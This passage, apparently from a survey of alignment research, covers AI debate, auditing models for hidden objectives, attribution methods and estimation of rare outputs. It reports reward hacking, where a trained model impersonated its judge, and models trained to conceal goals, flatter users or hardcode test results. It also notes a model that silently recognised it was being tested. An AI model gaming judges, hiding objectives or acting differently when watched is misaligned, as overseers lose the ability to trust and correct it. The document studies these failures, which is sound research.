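They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In an NP problem, a judge can quickly check a "yes" answer if someone supplies the right evidence, such as a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains every NP problem and probably much harder ones, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

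A complete winning strategy for a two-player game must cover every possible reply, so it may be far too long for a judge to read. Two debaters can instead play a single game, and the judge only has to check the final position. If the first player can force a win, the debater who claims this has a winning reply to every move the opponent makes. With optimal debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, but the same judge can settle only NP questions when judging answers directly.

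The analogy assumes optimal play and a judge who gets the last step right. Later theoretical work, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), weakens the first assumption by describing debates in which the honest side can win with limited computation. Experiments are needed to find out how often real judges get the last step right.

Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could see the whole image, so they had information the judge lacked.

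### Judges who can't see the evidence

Debate between language models has also worked best when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judges, who had to answer a question about it. Judges did better with two debaters than with one advisor, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The advantage shrank when the judges could read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters mainly helped them find evidence.

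*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to tasks such as maths, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Outside the hidden-passage tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Debate looked better when compared with a single advisor, but this baseline is easy to beat. In the standard version, called consultancy, the experimenter makes the advisor argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the advisor were perfectly persuasive, the judge would be right only 50% of the time, however much the advisor knew. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews these experiments, reports that judges agreed more with stronger advisors and became less accurate as a result. A fairer version, open consultancy, lets the advisor choose which answer to defend.

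### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy and hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

Debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss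 models, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second advisor didn't produce the same benefit, so the benefit didn't come only from extra compute. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and letting both sides respond to each other made no measurable difference. A single independent critique therefore did as well as the full debate for judging a finished answer.

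Some judges may also do worse with an adversarial format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisors work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but was 2.8–3.7% worse with stronger ones.

### Human judges

Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advisor, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

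Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but judges who read a debate started less accurate than the other group and finished not far above chance. The final gap between the groups was about nine points, with fewer than a hundred people in each, so it is weaker evidence than the improvement within the debate group.

Voting worked well in combination with debate. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Copies of Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern, benefiting from the vote but not from discussion.

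With models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rhetoric unrelated to the truth can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a technique such as jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and the researchers applied the techniques equally often to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. They kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so arbitrary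 jargon might matter less. But training a model to win debates would also select for techniques that work.

### Training against a judge

The original proposal was to train models through debate, but in most experiments a judge only gives a verdict on finished arguments. Training makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge may learn to exploit them instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

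In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique written by the same model that wrote the solution. The reward for the critique rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. Neither version used the correct answers in training.

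The baseline model soon learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with peaks of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers. The stability is probably worth more than the two extra points over the baseline, because stopping the baseline at its peak would require correct answers, as it did with ICM.

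The method needed careful restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to believe. When the judge's reasoning was turned off, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Adding a rebuttal helped with this weaker judge, though it had made no difference with the ordinary one.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately when trained only to do that. Identifying the correct verdict was evidently easier than convincing the judge of it, which is a problem for debate because the method relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood.

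### Why a vote can't replace oversight

The same experiment shows how little a vote protects against errors that all the voters share. In both versions, the researchers ran the judge eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward. If the judge's errors had been independent across runs, the model would have found it hard to fool it in most of them. But all eight verdicts came from the same judge, so a trick that worked on one run tended to work on the rest. The critic helped because it could point out a flaw that the judge would have missed again on another run.

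The arithmetic behind majority vote also assumes that wrong answers are accidents. If a model has a motive to mislead, so do its copies, and they can vote unanimously for a false answer. For example, Christiano and colleagues describe a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the vault's camera would believe. If the diamond had been stolen but the video still showed it in place, a hundred copies of the simulator would agree that it was safe. Different models might not share the motive, but they could still make the same error if their developers had trained them all on human judgements of the same video.

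Unlike a majority vote, judged debate gives one model a reason to contradict the other. For this to expose deception, the critic must be able to find it and the judge must recognise it when the critic points it out. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction both with and without a critic, and the critic again made the judge harder to exploit. A goal acquired in training is harder to override than an instruction in a prompt, and they left that case to future work.

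## Auditing for hidden objectives with internal tools, compared with questioning the model

Developers would most like to find hidden goals that a model acquired in training, but they have no collection of confirmed cases to test their methods on, so researchers make their own. In an auditing game, they train a model to keep a secret or pursue an unwanted goal, and to deny doing so. They then ask auditors, who can be people or other language models, to discover the secret or goal. The altered model is called a model organism, by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

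Because the researchers know the hidden objective, they can give auditors different tools and compare success rates. Questioning, the simple baseline, uses only the model's input and output text. It includes ordinary conversation and techniques that take the model out of its usual role, such as having it continue text that someone else started. Internal tools read or edit the model's activations.

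The argument for internal tools is that a model has to represent a secret to act on it. Training the model to deny the secret changes what it writes, but the secret should still be present in its activations whenever it affects the model's behaviour. An audit can still fail if the model isn't using the secret when the auditor looks, or if the tool can't distinguish the secret from everything else in the activations.

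### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known model organism with a hidden objective comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). Its objective was to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. The researchers trained it on fictional documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

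Three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and questioning, so we can't credit their success to any one tool.

Later researchers replaced the teams with language-model agents, which can repeat the game with different tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that agents in an earlier study succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional documents, but failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may have been just a complicated way to search the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on generic text, it didn't reliably help. It had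 latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias.

An ordinary text search worked well. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents there almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause in the later data and mostly searched that.

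Internal tools did best when agents had no training data to search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into sentences. These agents could identify the hidden objective, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. But the researchers chose which layer to read partly because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't have that guidance. At a later layer, the NLA's descriptions never mentioned reward models.

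### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared the two kinds of tools on simpler secrets. One type of model plays a game called Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second gives answers that suit a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A third follows instructions written in Base64, a standard text encoding, but never reveals what they mean.

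A small language model acted as the auditor and received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus the output of one tool. On ordinary requests, SAEs and the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words it makes most likely. The same tools gave almost no benefit when Cywiński and colleagues applied them to the original models, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping models.

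When the auditor asked about the secret directly, questioning worked better than internal tools. Techniques that had the model continue a partly written conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and Base64. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may hold no trace of it. This limits the argument for internal tools, since an auditor who doesn't know the secret may not know when the model is using it.

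On Taboo, almost nothing worked on direct questions. Internal tools had performed better in the paper's first draft, but the researchers had trained the Taboo models almost entirely on data about the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage disappeared.

A newer internal tool has narrowed the gap. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Their oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool, and scored 59% on Base64, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best questioning technique on two of the three secrets.

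### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using examples of evasive answers, and for some models they also penalised confessions.

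An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools all used questioning. A second language model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and the agent read the results. This raised success rates to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Questioning's lead depended heavily on the second model. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the same techniques succeeded 34.5–35.0% of the time, no better than conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing plain text, the agent never used it.

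The results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| Source of the behaviour | Penalty for confessing | Internal tools, average change from conversation alone | Questioning with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | +6.7 points | Up to 86.6% success |
| Documents | Yes | −3.5 points | Up to 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | No | Little change | Modest gains |
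| Demonstrations | Yes | −3.8 points | Gains of at most 2.1 points |

Internal tools beat plain conversation only on the easiest models, and even there they did much worse than the best questioning method. The 86.6% result came from having the model continue plain text. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this suits models trained on documents. Such a model may reproduce text similar to what it read. If so, the technique indirectly searches the training data, much like the successful SAE in Anthropic's game.

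Some internal tools did help with particular behaviours. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with conversation alone. It succeeded in eight runs with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with each of two questioning tools.

The agent often failed to use relevant evidence that the tools found. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE found latents for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Some of the internal tools' poor results may therefore be due to the agent, and a more capable investigator might make better use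 of the same output.

### When the model misdescribes itself

Internal tools should be most useful when a model's account of itself is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to approve a car purchase based on the car's age and price. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one.

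Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions an auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For an ideal auditor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information $W$ provides about $Y$ beyond what the auditor already has from the other three. If $I$ is 0.02 (about 0.03 bits), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help, however well it reads the activations.

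In the experiment, an agent saw ten decisions and predicted others. The table gives its accuracy with different kinds of extra evidence:

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
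| Vote among possible rules | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the decision. It beat the model's own explanation except when that explanation was truthful, as the argument for internal tools predicts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that SAE output had almost no relation to which attributes the rule used.

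The last row shows a baseline that uses neither a language model nor any internals. It lists simple decision rules that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. However, it has the advantage that the form of the rule is built in, and relevance patching was still better at identifying the attributes that mattered.

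### Translating activations into sentences

NLAs and activation oracles produce descriptions that people can read directly, but a fluent description may contain only what a reader could have worked out from the model's input. The natural control is a language model that answers the same questions after seeing only the input text.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using a task from earlier evaluations that asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. They tested two description methods: Patchscopes, which needs no training, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which fine-tunes the describing model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. In the control, the same model was given only the text and also scored 64%. With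 a Ministral model, the text-only control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on this task is therefore not evidence that a method can read a model's internal knowledge.

Li and colleagues then asked questions that the text couldn't answer. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, which included attributes such as favourite food, and used each method to look for these attributes in the model's activations. Neither method got any right, although the model had learned the facts. They also tried the reverse, training the describing model on such biographies but not the model it described. LIT gave the right favourite food 45% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but they couldn't have come from the described model.

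The secret-keeping models provide better evidence that descriptions can contain more than the input. The Taboo word never appears in the text, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original model, so the oracle had not learned the word either. Its 21% score must reflect information in the activations. The Base64 result is less convincing, because the secret instruction is in the prompt. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode it, and a stronger model could have read it without any activations.

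Anthropic's game falls somewhere in between. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained traces of the fictional Oxford documents. Learning about the study from either copy would help an auditor, but the NLA's mention of it is only weak evidence that the activation it was describing contained the idea.

The text-only control is harder to beat when a stronger model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate. The descriptions recovered information that Qwen could not report, but an auditor with a stronger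 model wouldn't have needed them.

The training objective doesn't rule out this problem. One half of an NLA writes a description of an activation, and the other half rebuilds the activation from the description. Training to reduce the rebuilding error is meant to make the description capture what the activation contains, but a description that copied the input text could also allow good rebuilding. Bazzani and Mossing found that every test score rose early in training, but some later fell while the rebuilding kept improving. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

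### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

Researchers planted the secrets in all these games, usually by briefly retraining a finished model, so the model's habit of denying them may be shallow. One hypothesis is that the model learns to keep the secret only when acting as an assistant, which would explain why questioning works so well when the questioner changes that role. Questioning could be much less effective at revealing a goal that developed over a long course of training, in a model that had learned to conceal it in many situations. If so, the games overstate how well questioning would work in the cases that matter most.

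AuditBench partly supports this. On the models that were hardest to audit, questioning lost nearly all its lead, but internal tools did worse than plain conversation. Making a model more secretive is therefore not enough to make internal tools the better choice.

Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find in activations, as the first draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper suggests. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Distillation, in which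 a new model learns the quirk from another model's answers, also lowered the average, to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues tested ordinary outputs only to check that they revealed little about the quirks, so the study doesn't show whether more realistic training would hurt questioning as much.

Unrealistic training also makes internal tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A realistic test would need an undamaged model that acquired its flaw gradually, and these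 two requirements may have opposite effects on the results.

Researchers can instead study behaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

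NLAs also provided evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned this in its output. The descriptions indicated the same in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, so evaluation rates only slightly above that mean little. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed this recognition less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

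These cases are more realistic than the games, but they don't include a comparison with questioning the model, as the games did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model whether a transcript came from a test might also work, but they prefer the NLA partly because a deceptive model could lie. That is the original argument for internal tools, and testing it would require questioning the model as well.

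## Principled methods that later caught up with their baselines

Some principled methods recovered after an early loss. Integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output, did badly on a well-known test of image explanations but later became a common tool for tracing computations in language models. The Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on theory, tried several ways of estimating rare outputs, and its more theoretical approach lost to an established statistical technique. Two years later, the centre beat random sampling on a related problem. Neither method later won the test it had lost, though. Integrated gradients succeeded on a different task, and the centre succeeded on much simpler networks.

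### An attribution method built from axioms

An attribution method divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The obvious way to do this is with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan and colleagues started instead from conditions that any good attribution should meet. Two of these axioms compare the input with a neutral reference input, such as a black image, or compare one network with another:

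- **Sensitivity.** If the input differs from the reference in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get some credit.
- **Implementation invariance.** If two networks give the same output for every possible input, their attributions must be the same, however each network computes its answer.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Suppose a model adds two numbers and caps the total at 1. The input (3, 0) gives an output of 1 and the reference (0, 0) gives 0, so sensitivity requires that the first number get credit. But slightly changing the 3 leaves the output at the cap, so the gradient for that number is zero.

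Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$. The credit for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the input (3, 1), the total reaches the cap a quarter of the way along the line. Both gradients are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each averages 0.25. The first number gets 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.25. These add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this equality always holds. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they also showed that no other method satisfies a set of axioms that includes the two above.

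However, the axioms don't determine the reference input, and the results depend on it. With a black reference, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat get no credit for the label "cat".

### Removing the important pixels

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues tested whether the pixels that a method ranks highest matter. They removed those pixels from every image, trained a new network from scratch on what was left and measured its accuracy, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. They retrained because accuracy might otherwise fall only because the network had never seen images with missing pixels. Removing any pixels can do some damage, so the fair comparison is with a random ranking, and integrated gradients did no better than that.

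Integrated gradients also did poorly in smaller experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for the method, and notes that a method can satisfy its axioms and still fail to highlight the features that contribute most.

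A defender could reply that retraining measures whether a new network needs the highlighted features, not whether the original network used them. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak alone, although the feet would do just as well. An integrated gradients explanation that highlighted the beak would be correct. But a new network trained on images without beaks could learn to use the feet, so accuracy would stay high and the correct explanation would fail the test.

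This can't be the whole explanation, because other methods did well despite the same difficulty. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, was among the best in both CIFAR-10 experiments. The 2021 paper suggests that smoothness helps, and smoothing one of its own attribution maps brought that method up to Grad-CAM's level. A network can probably fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours much more easily than a whole missing region. If so, the test partly measures whether a method removes pixels in clumps.

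### From pixels to circuits

The method did better at finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can reproduce the network's behaviour on a task, such as completing "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Researchers test each connection, or edge, by activation patching. They run the model on this sentence and on a corrupted one that calls for a different name, then replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every edge.

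Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once with gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for a component $c$ with activation $a_c$, a clean input $x$, a corrupted input $x'$ and a measure of the output $L$:

$$\text{score}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

EAP has the same weakness as the plain gradient. A natural choice for $L$ is the divergence between the patched model's predictions and its normal ones. Divergence is never negative and is zero when the predictions match, so the clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Suppose the divergence is $a^2$, with $a = 0$ in the clean run and $a = 1$ in the corrupted run. Patching would raise the divergence from 0 to 1, but EAP multiplies the change in $a$, which is 1, by the gradient at $a = 0$, which is 0, and so estimates an effect of 0.

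*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves this with integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. In the example, the gradient $2a$ averages 1 between the two runs, which gives the correct effect. The paper reports that EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP, meaning circuits that better preserved the model's behaviour when the researchers disabled the rest of the model.

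EAP-IG has also done well in later comparisons. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) tests ways of locating circuits on four tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists these as completing sentences with the right name, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and a reasoning challenge. Attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, were among the strongest. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), EAP-IG beat EAP-GP, a newer variant that changes the path to handle flat gradients better. On the name task, the area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 and 0.60 for EAP-IG on two models, and −0.97 and −0.70 for EAP-GP.

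### What changed between the two uses

The reference input became much less arbitrary. A black image is only one of many ways to represent the absence of a dog, but a corrupted sentence lets researchers ask specifically why the model answered "Ann" instead of another name. This also limits EAP-IG because, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, it needs a matching corrupted version of every input. That is easy to write for a sentence with two names and much harder for an open-ended conversation.

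The evaluation changed too. Hooker and colleagues judged an explanation of one network by training another, whereas researchers judge a circuit by intervening on the network it came from, which is close to what the attribution scores estimate. The main baseline was now EAP, which, unlike the random ranking, has the zero-gradient problem that integrated gradients was designed to solve.

The later success therefore supports averaging gradients along a path, which fixed a practical problem, more than it supports the axioms. The proof that the credits add up to the total change requires each feature to move in a straight line from its reference value to its actual value. In EAP-IG, the blended inputs move in a straight line, but the activations inside the network generally don't, because the layers before them are nonlinear. The scores can add up to more or less than the total change, so EAP-IG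 loses one of the guarantees that motivated the original method.

### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center's work concerns behaviour that testing may never reveal. If a model does something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs, a million tests will probably miss it, but it could still happen once the model is widely used. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next, using eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code.

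The tokens tested had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured with about 4.3 billion runs per model and input type. Each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always miss the token and give an estimate of zero.

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose the output occurs only for inputs that make up a millionth of the original distribution. If the new distribution produces those inputs half the time, each of them gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. About 500 of every 1,000 samples will then produce the output, and the average is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct probability. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One uses gradients to make tokens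 that help produce the output more likely at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by a technique developed to find jailbreaks.

**Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability of a rare output from the model's activations on ordinary samples, without searching for inputs that cause it. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each sample's final activation into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. For example, an output might require an unusual value of both parts, each of which occurs once in 10,000 samples. The real data will contain six or seven of each value but probably never both together. The synthetic data will contain about 43 activations with both, which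 gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, averaged over the eight input types. Quadratic logit decomposition beat a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. This baseline was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton also calibrated each method with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew, which a real user could not do.

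### Why the search won

Importance sampling works well when inputs that cause the rare output are easy to find, and in these small models gradients were apparently good enough for finding them. The version that adjusts each position separately did better on smaller models, while the random walk did better on larger ones, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

Activation extrapolation assumes that the parts it recombines are independent, which may be false. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. Suppose the first part is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is its square. The two are uncorrelated, but the first is never 1 when the second is 0. Recombining them would produce that impossible pair one time in nine.

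Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when inputs that cause the rare behaviour are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a signal that testers can't guess would present a similar problem. Using importance sampling to reduce a rare behaviour also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find bad cases and train on them, so it adds little to existing practice.

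### Sampling as the baseline to beat

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reorganised its research around beating random sampling. Its post *Competing with sampling* explains that the centre previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. The post also gives an example of how understanding a network's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to observe it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

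The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that allows an estimator to do at least as well as sampling in the same time. With time for 100 runs, for example, the estimator's squared error should be at most a hundredth of the variance of the output. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which means it must derive its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples, although the centre has no formal definition of this. An early version of the principle had a loophole that allowed the explanation to contain the answer, so the revised version requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

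The conjecture is very ambitious, since it would imply that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The Alignment Research Center started with problems that involve no training, such as estimating the probability that a random point satisfies a long list of random linear conditions. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on this problem and two related ones.

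### A win on wide random networks

The clearest win came in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. The task is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

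With a single hidden layer, we can calculate the average output exactly without running the network. Suppose a neuron receives $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. This sum also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so after negative values are set to zero, the neuron's average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.399. A second neuron, whose sum has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, averages 0.798. If the network's output is three times the first neuron minus the second, its average is 3 × 0.399 − 0.798 = 0.399.

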